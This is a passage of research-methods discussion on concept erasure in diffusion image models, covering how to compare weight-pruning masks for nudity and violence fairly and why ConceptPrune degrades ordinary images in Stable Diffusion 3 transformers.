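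Masks of equal size can differ in how much of their target concept they remove. If one deletion removes 80% of the nudity and the other removes 20% of the violence, the first is more likely to cause side effects. A fair comparison measures the effect on violence when nudity has been halved, and the effect on nudity when violence has been halved.

The experiment should also score weights in more than one way. A gradient-based score like that of Orgad and colleagues would be a good second method, because it can distinguish weights that help produce nudity from weights that suppress it. The masks from the two methods needn't match, but if only one method supports separate neurons, the result reflects the scoring method rather than the denoiser.

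Transformers will be harder to test than U-Nets. When Li and colleagues adapted ConceptPrune to Stable Diffusion 3, it removed nudity from every picture but lowered the CLIP score on ordinary captions from 25.37 to 15.34. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same method slightly raised the score. Researchers would need a localisation method that does less damage to ordinary images before they could compare masks in transformers.
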